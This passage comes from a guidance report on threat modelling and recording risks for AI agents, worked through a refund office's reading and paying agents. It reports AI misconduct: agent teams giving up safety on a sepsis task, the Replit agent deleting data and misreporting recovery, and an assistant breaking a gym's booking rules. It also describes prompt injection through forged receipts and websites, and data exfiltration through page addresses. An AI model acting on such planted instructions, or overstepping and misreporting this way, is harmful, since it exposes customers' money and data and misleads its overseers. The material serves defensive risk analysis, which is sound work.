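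Teams sacrificed safety much more often than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So neither a single agent's behaviour nor a team's behaviour on another job predicted how a team of copies of the same model would behave.

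The likely reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Coders kept to their own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. On the sepsis job, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap between single agents and teams. On the news job they accounted for 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them, so neither figure proves that they caused the gap.

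Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the system's safety requirements with one agent that was responsible for safety and had the authority to change any part of the program. Similarly, someone in the refund office should be responsible for whether it pays the right people, even if different people own the payment tool and the reading agent.

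### Separate agents for separate users

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people and compete for a shared resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for software changes, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and friends sharing a group order or booking. They compared a coordinator, a single agent serving everyone, with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could message each other. Each request was within the ability of current models, so that any difference would reflect coordination and not skill.

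| Setting and measure | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, one member of the group made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honored such requests about twice as often as the team did. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of cases, but could see it when ordering in only 47% to 67%.

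Fixes aimed at the interaction between agents worked well. The researchers reran group orders in which Opus 5 teams had ignored the request. With no other change, the teams honoured it 45.5% of the time, compared with 47.4% when only one lead agent could place the order. Blocking the order until the agent had read all its messages raised the figure to 73.1%. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3%, above the coordinator's. A team's poor result can therefore be improved, but the remedies differed between settings, so the office would have to find out which one suits its own system.

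Neither study tested whether several weaknesses in one agent make each other worse. Both compared teams with a single agent, and the teams usually did worse. The studies are good evidence that testing agents separately can't predict how a group will perform, but they don't show how likely R1 and R4 are to combine. The refund team has to judge that from its scenarios and its own trials. The studies' conditions also differed from the refund office's. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models and goals that conflicted by design, while Paliskara and colleagues studied users whose interests competed. The refund office's two agents work for the same employer, and only one of them can pay.

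### The case for fixing single flaws first

People who prefer a careful list of single risks can reply that many incidents need only one serious flaw, usually too much access, as in the Replit deletion. ASD's ACSC writes that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. The procurement example supports this, because the attacker could not have used the agent to approve payments if the organisation had kept it out of the financial systems.

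There is also some evidence from ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports on studies from 1999 to 2004, which found that one or two factors caused most failures and that progressively fewer failures needed three or more. NIST has not seen a failure that involved more than six. This supports considering single flaws first, then pairs, then larger combinations. The evidence is weaker for agents, because their input is free text with no fixed set of values to combine, and because attackers look for combinations that would rarely occur by accident.

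The strongest argument for this side is that fixing one flaw can remove many combinations at once. Dropping the notes removes three of the refund agent's nine pairs, and keeping the agent that reads email away from the other tools removes three more. The lethal trifecta relies on the same idea. A team that spends a week on scenarios before making such changes wastes much of that time.

However, the office could not tell from the separate scores which flaws to fix. The notes tied for the lowest score on the list, and access to every record scored only 8. A team working down the list from the top would have dealt with the notes last, or accepted the risk they posed. Starting with single flaws is a good approach only if the team removes unnecessary access whatever its score, as least privilege requires.

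The UK's NCSC recommends looking at both individual components and the whole system. *More aspects of managing risks*, a course page from Tampere University, suggests that component-level methods suit individual technical parts and simpler systems, while a system-level view helps explain interactions between people, technology and processes. For the refund office, it makes sense to remove excess access first and then screen the remaining risks.

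After the redesign, three of the nine pairs remain: R1 with R6, R2 with R3, and R4 with R6. The redesign also creates a new part for the team to list, the form that the reading agent sends to the paying agent. Mismatches between the form and the customer's record go to the approver, so a reading agent that misreads 5% of 500 emails a day could add 25 cases to the usual 40 and make approval by habit more likely. The office should measure that error rate in its trial before deciding how many approvers it needs.

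## What to write down

The 5% error rate for the reading agent is a guess. Everyone on the refund team knows that today, but a colleague who joins in a year may mistake it for a measurement unless someone writes down where it came from.

The record should let that colleague find out what the team assumed, what it found, what it decided and who made each decision, and then check whether the reasoning still holds. Teams most often leave out the reasons needed for that check. For example, a team might write only "we accepted the risk of misdirected replies", which nobody can check. If it adds "because replies go only to the address on the customer's record", anyone with access to the reply tool can check whether that is still true.

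### Purpose, scope and red lines

The record starts with the problem the agent is meant to solve, which for this office might be paying valid refunds within ten working days. It then lists the uses the office excludes.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had approved. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that organisations should document which activities are inside and outside an agent's intended scope before they deploy it, and identify any red lines it must not cross. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that formal guidance will eventually replace the advice, so a team should note which version it followed.

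The refund office could write:

- **In scope:** reading claims sent to the refund mailbox, paying refunds of up to £200, and sending standard letters.
- **Out of scope:** complaints, changes to a customer's details, claims from estates, and payment by instalments.
- **Red lines:** paying into an account that isn't on the customer's record, sending one customer's details to another person, paying more than £200 on a claim without approval, and changing its own instructions, limits or logs.

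An out-of-scope email goes to a clerk and work carries on. If an agent crosses a red line, the office stops it and investigates.

A red line should be something that code can enforce and a tester can try to break. "Never pay a dishonest claim" meets neither condition. Exact wording matters because, the NCSC says, an agent "may interpret instructions and goals in literal or unexpected ways". The NCSC also warns that an agent on a long task may lose a constraint when the system compresses earlier text to save space, and that prompts alone are not enough. The office should therefore write beside each red line which tool or code, other than the system prompt, enforces it.

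The scope should also state how closely people supervise each kind of action. The NCSC distinguishes between approval before an action, monitoring by people who can step in, and no human review. Refunds above £200 belong in the first group and smaller ones in the second, but only while somebody is watching. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run experiments in office hours at first and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. If the refund office wrote an office-hours limit into its scope and enforced it in the payment tool, the agent could not make 3,840 payments over a weekend.

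### Parts, credentials and assumptions

The dated data flow diagram comes next, followed by an inventory of tools, data stores and credentials. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks for an inventory that includes how the parts connect and depend on one another. For each tool, the refund team would note what it can read or change and which agent can call it. For each credential, they would note what it gives access to, when it expires and who can cancel it. The record should never contain the credentials themselves, because that would make it a target for theft.

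The NCSC wants teams to consider the services an agent can reach indirectly as well as directly. For example, many websites send password-reset links by email. If someone once used the refund mailbox to open an account with a courier company, an agent that can read the mailbox may be able to take over that account.

The inventory also needs version numbers for the model, the system prompt and any threat catalogue the team used. The code of practice recommends logging every change to the system prompt and other settings that affect how the system works.

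Assumptions deserve a list of their own, because they go out of date without anyone touching the design:

| Assumption | Basis | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The reading agent misreads 5% of emails | Guess | Count its errors on the 3,000 old emails |
| The payment system accepts idempotency keys | The supplier's brochure | Send the same request twice in the supplier's test system |
| Each email address belongs to one customer | A caseworker knows this is false for some relatives | Search the records for shared addresses |
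| Some hidden instructions will succeed | Published tests of current models | Repeat the forged-receipt test with each new model |

The third assumption is wrong but still useful, because it shows a developer why the lookup tool needs the claim number as well as the sender's address.

An assumption about a model should name the model. If the UK AI Security Institute had recorded "open internet access is acceptable for these models" for its tests, the entry would have become visibly out of date as soon as a new model arrived.

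### Single risks and combined risks

The UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit includes a spreadsheet for recording risks. Teams enter each risk, their assessment of it and the actions they will take to treat it, and the spreadsheet calculates the risk score. The toolkit also has a dashboard that shows the overall risk profile and the chances of different degrees of success and failure.

Teams don't have to use the workbook. The UK government accepts an existing risk register if people can see and update the risks, mitigations and owners in it. An office that already has a register should probably keep using it, because two lists of the same risks will soon differ.

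The toolkit's guidance doesn't cover linking one risk to another, so the refund office has to add that itself. A combined risk needs its own number, scenario, score and owner, plus a list of the single risks that make it up. Each single risk should also list the combined risks it belongs to, because most people will start from the single entry. A developer who wants to loosen the restrictions on the lookup tool will open R2, see a score of 8, and need to find out there that a combined risk with a score of 16 depends on it. The workbook from PRA for AI, a project that applies probabilistic risk assessment to AI, includes a step on how risks interact and spread.

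The owner matters even more for a combined risk, because different people may look after the mailbox, the customer records and the letters.

### Controls and tests

Controls belong in a separate list because several entries often rely on the same control. The combined risks in this extract are C1, the theft of bank details (R1, R2 and R3); C2, repeated false payments (R1 and R4); and C3, the false remark that causes wrong payments for months (R4 and R5).

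| Control | Entries that depend on it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| K1: lookups return only the sender's record | R2, C1 | Request other customers' records |
| K2: replies go only to the address on record | R3, C1 | Submit emails that ask for a reply elsewhere |
| K3: payments to one bank account stop at £200 a day | R4, C2 | Request a further payment to the same account that day |
| K4: the agents keep no notes between cases | R5, C3 | Check that neither agent has a notes tool |

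Sooner or later someone will suggest bringing the notes back so that customers don't have to explain a delay twice. The last row shows which risks would return.

For each test, the team should record the date, the versions involved, the number of attempts and the result. A reader needs the number of attempts to judge how much a pass proves.

### Sign-off, rejected options and triggers

Some risk remains after all controls are in place, and a named person with the authority to accept it must do so. The Australian government's *Internal review and next steps*, part of its assessment form for AI projects, has a simple format for legal review. The adviser states whether they are or are not satisfied that the project meets legal requirements, adds any comments, and gives their name, position and the date. They repeat the review after significant changes. The "are not" option is worth copying because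 a form with room only for approval encourages people to approve.

The UK government's *Integrated Agents* covers agents that staff configure for themselves in office software. It asks for written approval from a manager or responsible officer before anyone activates one. The agent then goes into an internal inventory with a detailed description of its behaviour, so that administrators can quickly see how many agents they have and what each one does. Later audits check whether the agents behave as described, which is impossible if the description is only "handles refunds". The refund office is building its agents from scratch, but written approval and an inventory suit it equally well.

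As well as a signature for the decision to start, the office needs to record the names of the people who will run the system. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that in May 2026 the NCSC asked teams to assign five roles before deployment: who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. For the person who can stop it, the refund office should also write down a deputy and a telephone number that somebody answers whenever the agents are running.

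Rejected options are easy to leave out because they seem irrelevant by the time anyone writes the record. Recording them saves the next team from repeating the discussion and shows when a reason no longer applies. The first one to record is not using an agent at all. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to consider the full range of solutions for repetitive tasks, including cutting back or dropping low-value processes. Suppose a third of the office's refunds go to people who paid twice because the payment page was slow. Repairing the page would remove those claims with no risk from hidden instructions. If the office used an agent anyway, the entry should explain why, for instance because the page belongs to a supplier whose contract runs until 2028, so that readers know to reconsider the decision then.

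Every entry ends with its review triggers, the changes or events that oblige the team to reopen it.

### Two completed entries

These are the entries for access to every record (R2) and for the theft it makes possible (C1). The names, dates and test results are invented, and the scores come from the earlier list and attack tree. The scores don't account for separating reading from paying, which makes the theft even less likely.

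| | R2 (single) | C1 (combined) |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The lookup tool returns the record of a customer who has nothing to do with the case | A hidden instruction leads to a lookup of other customers, and a reply sends their bank details to a stranger |
| Links | Part of C1 | R1, then R2, then R3 |
| Assumption | Address and claim number together identify one customer | Some hidden instructions will succeed |
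| Before controls | Likelihood 2, impact 4, score 8 | Likelihood 4, impact 4, score 16 |
| Controls | K1 | K1, K2 |
| Latest test | 9 November 2026: 500 requests for other customers' records, none returned | 10 November 2026: 300 forged receipts, no details sent |
| After controls | Likelihood 1, impact 4, score 4 | Likelihood 1, impact 4, score 4 |
| If K1 fails | Score 8 | Score 12 |
| Rejected option | A rule in the system prompt, because the model may not follow it | A filter for hidden instructions on its own, because the score stays at 16 |
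| Decision | Treat, although 8 is below the threshold, because C1 depends on K1 | Treat, then accept what remains |
| Owner | P. Hughes, records manager | J. Marsh, head of refunds |
| Accepted by | J. Marsh, 16 November 2026 | D. Rowe, finance director, 16 November 2026 |
| Reopen if | Anyone changes the lookup tool or gives another agent access to the records | K1 or K2 changes, or an agent gains a new way to send text out |

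The row for a failure of K1 shows how urgent a fault is. When the lookup limit breaks, the office could carry on and repair it later if R2 were the only risk. But C1 returns to the threshold of 12, so the office has to treat it and should stop the agents until the limit works again.

### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act sets the strictest documentation duties, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of such a system to establish, document and maintain a risk management process throughout the system's life, with regular reviews. The provider must also judge the remaining risk acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall, and a register of single risks covers only the first of these judgements.

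Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the system's purpose and design, the risk management process and the changes made to the system during its life. An organisation that builds a high-risk system for its own use counts as a provider.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties, so the August 2026 start date in many older guides is out of date. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The rules were delayed partly because the harmonised standards weren't ready. Providers that follow these officially recognised standards are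 presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes more cosmetic than real. On that view, the extra time is for preparing, because the duties are still coming.

The refund office is British, so the Act probably won't apply to it. A similar office in the EU would need legal advice, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. An agent that refunds overpaid fees probably falls outside that category, but one that reclaimed housing support would be much more likely to fall within it.

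The British code of practice is voluntary. It marks its provisions as requirements ("shall") or recommendations ("should"), and several concern records:

- Anyone deciding whether to create an AI system shall document the problem it addresses, the security risks and the plans for reducing them.
- Developers shall keep an audit trail of the system's design and of how they manage its models, datasets and prompts.
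- Operators that choose a poorly documented model or component shall justify the choice in writing, for example because no other supplier offers one.
- Developers should document the intended scope, limitations, guardrails, likely failures and a suggested frequency of review.

The UK government wrote the code as the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. That standard, ETSI EN 304 223, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. An NCSC blog post from May 2026, which New Business republished, points organisations to the standard and treats agents as covered by it. The standard isn't one of the AI Act's harmonised standards, so following it doesn't create a presumption that a provider complies with the Act.

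ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard, gives guidance on when to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and society and how to document them, including foreseeable misuse. Applying it to the refund office would add questions that security records tend to omit, such as what happens to customers who have no email address.

The legal duty most likely to apply to the refund office today comes from data protection law. UK organisations must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people. The toolkit also recommends this assessment as a treatment for privacy and fairness risks. The office can reuse its diagram and inventory for it.

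### Long documents or short records

A team can keep all this in a single full document. A lawyer or auditor can read it from start to finish, and it has room for the reasoning behind each decision. But people who change the system seldom open it. Sixty pages take two hours to read at two minutes a page, and a developer changing one line of the payment tool won't spend that long. After a few months the document describes a system that no longer exists, which is worse than having no document if managers still rely on it.

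The alternative is a set of short text files, one for each entry, stored with the agent's code. A developer who changes the lookup tool can then update R2 in the same step, and a colleague reviews both changes together. The file history shows who changed what and when. Before each release, a small program could compare the tools in the harness settings with those in the inventory and block the release if they differ. This would catch, for example, a notes tool that someone gave the paying agent without adding it to the inventory.

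Short records also have gaps. The office can halve the number of approvers, or a supplier can update a model without changing its name, and no file will change. The head of refunds is responsible for accepting the risks recorded in the code repository, but she is unlikely to look there. If the developers use a coding agent, it may be able to rewrite the record along with the code, so a person should approve every change to these files.

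Short records are the better choice for a small office, together with a two-page summary for managers to read and sign. The summary would contain the scope, the red lines, every combined risk, and any single risk with an impact of 4 or 5. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* permits this, since it allows organisations to meet the code by methods other than the ones it describes. A provider under the AI Act will need the full documentation, but much of it can come from the same records.

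A good record is also useful to a thief, because it lists the weaknesses the office has accepted, the exact limits and the test attacks that worked. Someone who learns that the cap is £200 a day for each account could open ten accounts to get around it.

A control should not depend on secrecy. The limit on lookups holds even if every customer has read about it, whereas a filter for certain phrases loses most of its value once people know which phrases it looks for. If publishing a control would defeat it, the office should record that as a weakness.

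A public body can't keep everything private. The toolkit includes a question on whether teams have complied with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which British public bodies publish information about the algorithmic tools they use. The refund office can publish the agents' purpose and scope, who is responsible for them and how to challenge a decision. It can keep the size of the caps, the unresolved weaknesses and the successful test attacks in a restricted file.

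The code of practice requires operators to tell end-users, preferably in detail, about security threats that the developers couldn't resolve. This seems to conflict with keeping working attacks private, but the code's end-users include employees who work with the system. The office can explain to its approvers exactly how a hidden instruction in a receipt might mislead them without publishing a receipt that does so.

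The office's AI systems must also be unable to read the restricted file. Otherwise, if the office later adds an assistant that searches its shared folders to answer customers' questions, a stranger could ask it for the payment limits.

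## When to repeat the analysis

D. Rowe, the finance director, accepted the remaining risk of stolen bank details (C1) on 16 November 2026. That acceptance covers the agents with the tools, model and customers they had that day. Any of these could change within a month, so the office has to know which changes cancel the acceptance and what to look at again.

### From first idea to retirement

Each stage of an agent's life brings new evidence and a new decision, so the team reopens a different question each time.

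| Stage | Question to reopen | New evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of use | Should an agent do this job at all? | Records of the present service, such as false claims and misaddressed letters | Agent, web form or a repaired payment page |
| Design | What could the agent reach, and which capabilities meet? | Data flow diagram, list of tools, suppliers' documents | Which tools, permissions and limits to build |
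| Build | Does the code match the design? | Working code, settings, actual credentials | What to correct before testing |
| Test | Do the limits hold, and how often does the model make mistakes? | Results from old emails and forged receipts | Whether the agent may see live email |
| Limited release | Were the estimates right? | Clerks' disagreements, real errors, approvers' workload | Whether to extend, hold or reduce the agent's autonomy |
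| Full operation | What has changed since the last review? | Logs, incidents, suppliers' notices, new attacks | Whether to carry on, change something or stop |
| Retirement | What remains after the agent stops? | Inventory of credentials and stored data | What to revoke, delete or hand over |

Teams can easily skip the analysis at the build stage because they have just finished analysing the design, but developers also make security decisions while building. Suppose the payment system's standard login also allows changes to customers' bank details, and a more restricted login would take a week to arrange. A developer with a deadline uses the standard one. The arrow on the diagram is still labelled "pay refund", although the agent can now change bank details too.

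Under the UK government's toolkit, teams should reassess risks throughout a system's life. During limited release, the team can do this for the first time with real counts instead of guesses. The office guessed that the reading agent misreads 5% of emails. If the true figure is 8%, misreadings send 40 cases a day to the approver instead of 25, in addition to the usual 40. The team would then raise the likelihood of approval by habit (R6) from 4 to 5, and its score from 8 to 10. That is still below the threshold of 12, but the office might reasonably keep the agents at the £20 limit until it has a second approver.

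Retirement tends to get the least attention. *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), treats it as a separate phase. The organisation should revoke every key, service account and plugin registration, delete stored prompts and outputs, and record what it deleted, when and who did it. Suppliers should confirm in writing that they have removed their copies. In one of the worked examples, a department also checks that no other process depends on the AI assistant it is switching off.

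Handing over to a replacement also carries risks. NCSC-IE's *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) includes an invented case in which spies compromise a water-monitoring system that is about to be replaced, and the false readings hide contamination. If the refund office runs its old and new agents side by side for a few weeks, both could pay the same claim unless they share idempotency keys.

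### Advice for builders and for buyers

The guidance that ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies published in May 2026 sorts the risks of agents into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. It gives advice for four stages (design, development, deployment and operation) and names the main audience for each.

The agencies want practitioners to understand threats and anticipate risks before development, but their main advice on threat modelling comes under deployment, in a part meant mostly for vendors and operators. There is good reason to put it there, because an agent can greatly change the threats to the system it joins. For example, the same email assistant poses a much larger risk in a hospital than in a florist's shop.

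But builders need to start before deployment. The design advice doesn't include a method for anticipating risks, and the recommendation to try STPA on proposed systems appears near the end, among measures against future risks. An appendix lists threat modelling as part of development, but it points to OWASP's general Top 10 and to MITRE's ATT&CK and D3FEND, which mainly concern ordinary software and networks. The AI catalogues are in the deployment advice. A developer who used only the appendix could finish a threat model without considering prompt injection, so builders should read the deployment advice first.

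Buyers have less control over the design, and they lose most of it when they sign the contract. The agencies suggest that operators consult the design advice when sourcing an agent. Before signing, a buyer can also draw its own data flow diagram, with the vendor's agent as one box. It can then ask the vendor whether individual tools can be switched off by the buyer, whether the vendor will give notice before changing the model, and who can read the logs. If the vendor refuses tool controls, notice of model changes and access to logs, the buyer cannot tell when its threat model is out of date.

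Neither the developer of a model nor its deployer can do the whole analysis. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that developers can anticipate a model's likely uses and assess general risks, while deployers can apply controls such as sandboxes and least privilege. No model developer knows, for example, that some of the refund office's customers share an email address with a relative. The office builds its own agents but rents the model, so it needs the advice for both builders and buyers.

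### Irish and Australian guidance

Ireland released its guidelines and the accompanying risk assessment on 30 June 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI guidelines set out for public sector adoption*. The two documents place threat modelling at different stages. In the risk assessment, NCSC-IE puts it in the design phase and lists a missing threat model among that phase's risks. In the guidelines, NCSC-IE asks about it under development. In one of the guidelines' worked examples, a department building a public chatbot decides during design to separate the public part from the internal one, but completes its threat model only during development.

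That order worked because the designers already knew what they were defending against. A less experienced team could discover during development that it had put the boundary in the wrong place. It is safer to make a rough threat model during design and a detailed one once there is code to examine. The Irish guidelines contain less about agents than the joint guidance does, but they cover retirement and are more specific about when to retest.

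Reviews often miss the harness, which the Australian Signals Directorate reports is becoming more important to security. Digital Policy Alert's *Australian Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses* dates the updated guidance to 13 July 2026. According to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*, the directorate also urges controls in the harness. An update to the harness can remove controls placed there. For example, a new version might retry failed tool calls automatically, which would bring back the double payment even though the model and the tools had not changed.

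### Changes that should reopen an entry

The refund office could use these triggers:

- A new model version may respond differently to the same text.
- A new tool or permission gives hidden instructions something more to do.
- A new data source is another place where strangers can leave text. Scanned letters would be one, if the office began to accept claims by post.
- A change to the harness can alter what the model sees, or what happens after it asks for a tool.
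- More autonomy removes a person who was catching mistakes. If the approval threshold rises from £200 to £500, nobody checks the refunds in between.
- A new user group can break an assumption about customers. An accountant who claims for fifty clients from one address would confuse a lookup that expects each sender to be one customer.
- A changed supplier may not offer what the old one did. A new payment provider might not accept idempotency keys.
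- An incident or near miss shows that the threat model left something out or rated it wrongly.
- A newly published attack can make a step easier than the team assumed.

Incidents at other organisations are also a reason to repeat the analysis. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the case to the joint guidance's warnings about agents that reach a goal in unintended ways. The refund office can use this case to check, in a few minutes, whether any of its tools lets an agent change one customer's record while handling another's claim.

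### A new model behind the same code

A model update can invalidate findings even if the office's code has not changed. The code acts on the model's replies, so a measurement of the model's behaviour applies only to the version the team tested.

Two of the 2026 studies described earlier show how much results can differ between models. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded far less often against the newer GPT-6 Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task, however, working in a team reduced safety far more with Claude Opus 4.6 than with the earlier Opus 4.1, although the instructions and the division of work were the same. An office that had approved a team of agents based on the Opus 4.1 result would have underestimated the loss of safety with Opus 4.6.

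Improving a model's abilities can also expose a weakness. Suppose the reading agent passed the forged-receipt test partly because its model could not read faint white text. A successor with better vision would read the text and might follow its instructions. The earlier result was accurate, but it reflected the old model's poor vision as well as its resistance to attack.

In an older case, from 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States suspended its chatbot, Tessa, which had given harmful dieting advice after a move to generative AI. NCSC-IE attributes this to insufficient testing and risk assessment after the update. That change was much bigger than a new version of the same model, but both kinds of change need testing.

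In its guidelines, NCSC-IE asks for a documented process for retesting after major patches, model updates and changes to system prompts. The limits on lookups, replies and payments (K1 to K3) are in ordinary code, so the refund office can just rerun their tests quickly. But it needs to fully repeat the tests for the rate of misread emails and for forged receipts.

The supplier may also change a model without announcing it. To detect this, the office could give the reading agent 500 randomly chosen old emails each week and count the errors. At the assumed error rate of 5%, the office would expect about 25 errors. It would see 35 or more only about 3% of the time if the rate were unchanged, but about 99% of the time if the rate had doubled. This test might miss a change in how the model treats hidden instructions, so the weekly batch should also include some forged receipts.

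ASD's ACSC recommends keeping a way to return to a version known to behave well. A rented model makes this harder, because the supplier will eventually withdraw the old version. The office should ask for the withdrawal date and schedule its tests before then.

### Adding web search to the refund agent

Suppose that in spring 2027 the clerks ask for a web search tool. Many receipts come from companies they don't know, and they spend a lot of time checking that these companies exist. With a few lines of settings, a developer connects the tool to the paying agent, which decides the claims.

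In the joint guidance, ASD's ACSC lists web search both as a route for indirect prompt injection and as an example of a change in access that teams should evaluate. Here, web search undoes the separation of reading from paying. The paying agent now also reads strangers' text, so it has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. The form between the two agents also needs a new box for the company's name, which would let a few of the sender's own words through.

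A thief could invent a company, print its name on a receipt and publish a website for it with a hidden instruction. The paying agent would search for the name, open the site and perhaps follow the instruction. The agent could also leak data through the tool by putting a customer's bank details into the address of a page it requests from the thief's site.

| Entry | What web search changes | Reopen? |
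|---|---|---|
| R1: hidden instructions | They can now reach the paying agent from a web page | Yes |
| R2: access to every record | Nothing, as the lookup tool is the same | No |
| R3: replies to any address | Replies are no longer the only way to send text out | Yes |
| R6: approval by habit | Claims from companies with no website may go to the approver | Yes |
| C1: theft of bank details | The limit on replies (K2) no longer blocks every exit | Yes |
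| C2: repeated false payments | A web page could tell the agent to pay again, though the daily cap (K3) still applies | Yes |
| C3: false remark in the notes | A false web page could influence case after case, as a note would have done | Yes |

The score for C1 stays at 4, because lookups still return only the sender's record (K1). However, checking only the score would miss that one of the entry's triggers has occurred: "an agent gains a new way to send text out". Rowe's acceptance therefore lapses, and the tool should stay off until Rowe has seen a new assessment. The second line of defence has gone, so if K1 failed now, the score would rise to 16 instead of 12. J. Marsh's acceptance of R2 still stands, because neither of that entry's triggers has occurred.

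Three pairs of risks (R1 with R2, R3 and R4) also become possible again. The redesign had removed them by keeping strangers' text away from the agent that holds the tools. Previously, a thief who forged a customer's address and knew the claim number would have gained nothing, because the reply went to the real customer. With web search, the agent could send that customer's details to the thief's site.

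C3 can happen without a thief. An old forum post that wrongly describes a company's receipts as valid could mislead the agent every time the company's name comes up. The control for C3 is that the agents have no notes tool (K4). The test for that control would still pass, because the team wrote it for the notes, but the risk was always that text from outside would return in later cases.

In this case the clerks need much less than a web search. Companies House, the British company register, lets software look up a company by its number. The office's code could send the number from the receipt and return only "active", "dissolved" or "not found" to the paying agent. The number has a fixed format, so the code can reject any other text a stranger might have written. Receipts without a number, such as those from sole traders, would go to a clerk. The team would still reopen C1, because some text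 leaves the office, but the review would take minutes and Rowe would have little reason to refuse.

### Tracing an incident back with CAST

Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST) works backwards from an incident to the flaws in the control structure that allowed it. Like STPA, it comes from Leveson's work and uses a diagram of controllers, commands and feedback. ASD's ACSC recommends it for finding the system-level causes of security incidents in agents.

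Take an invented incident. A customer emails a claim for £120, hears nothing for two days and telephones the office. A clerk pays the refund during the call, and the agent pays the same claim that afternoon. A hasty investigation would conclude that the clerk should have checked, and the office would send the clerks a reminder. With CAST, the team takes five steps:

1. It collects the facts, including the order of events, the loss and the hazard. Here the hazard is H1, a payment that no valid, unpaid claim supports.
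2. It draws the control structure that should have prevented the hazard. The telephone clerks turn out to be missing from the office's drawing.
3. It asks what each controller knew and why its action made sense at the time. The clerk saw an unpaid claim. The agent saw one too, because telephone payments appear in the record only the next morning. Managers had told the clerks to settle small claims during the call.
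4. It looks for flaws that affect the structure as a whole. Nobody was responsible for both ways of paying, and nobody had treated the clerks' new instructions as a change that affected the agent.
5. It decides what to change and later checks whether the changes worked.

The third step keeps the team from stopping once it has blamed someone. Everyone acted reasonably given what they could see, so a reminder would not prevent the next double payment. Instead, the team would move the idempotency key into the payment system, which would create one key per claim, regardless of who pays it. The team would also add the clerks to the control structure and make "a new way to pay a refund" a review trigger. The reopened threat model would then cover any other pair of controllers that handle the same money, such as an old agent and its replacement.

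An LLM makes the third step harder. Investigators can ask a clerk what they were thinking, but an agent's account of its own reasons may be wrong, just as Replit's agent was wrong about whether the deleted data could be recovered. The logs are better evidence, and should hold the text the model received, each tool call and each result. ASD's ACSC advises that agents should have no write access to them. Without such logs, the office can establish that the agent paid twice but not what the record showed at the time.

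Using CAST for every misread receipt is probably too much work. The office could reserve it for incidents that reached a customer or crossed a red line, and for near misses where harm was avoided only by luck.

### By the calendar or after each change

Event-driven reviews focus effort on what has changed, and do so promptly. With only an annual review, a change would go unexamined for six months on average. Official advice can change faster than that. According to Digital Policy Alert, Australia issued guidance on advanced AI models on 9 April 2026 and updated it on 30 April and 13 July.

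But a trigger works only if an event occurs and somebody notices it. In the joint guidance's procurement example, other agents gradually came to rely on one agent's output. That agent's permissions never changed, so a trigger for new permissions would not have fired. Conditions outside the system can also change while the system stays the same. The American property company Zillow closed its home-buying business in 2021 after a pricing model trained on past sales failed to keep up with the market. NCSC-IE puts the losses at around $300 million.

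NCSC-IE's guidelines combine the two approaches by having organisations retest outside components on a regular schedule and whenever the components change. In the example of an office assistant, the security team reviews the logs each month and checks that an update hasn't reset the setting that keeps the department's data out of model training.

The refund office could do much the same. It would reopen the affected entries whenever a change on the trigger list occurred. Each month it would briefly check settings and permissions against the inventory, and each quarter it would look at slow changes, such as those in the number of cases per approver. Once a year, somebody from outside the team would read the whole threat model. An agent that pays out public money has high privileges, and ASD's ACSC recommends regular third-party reviews for such systems.

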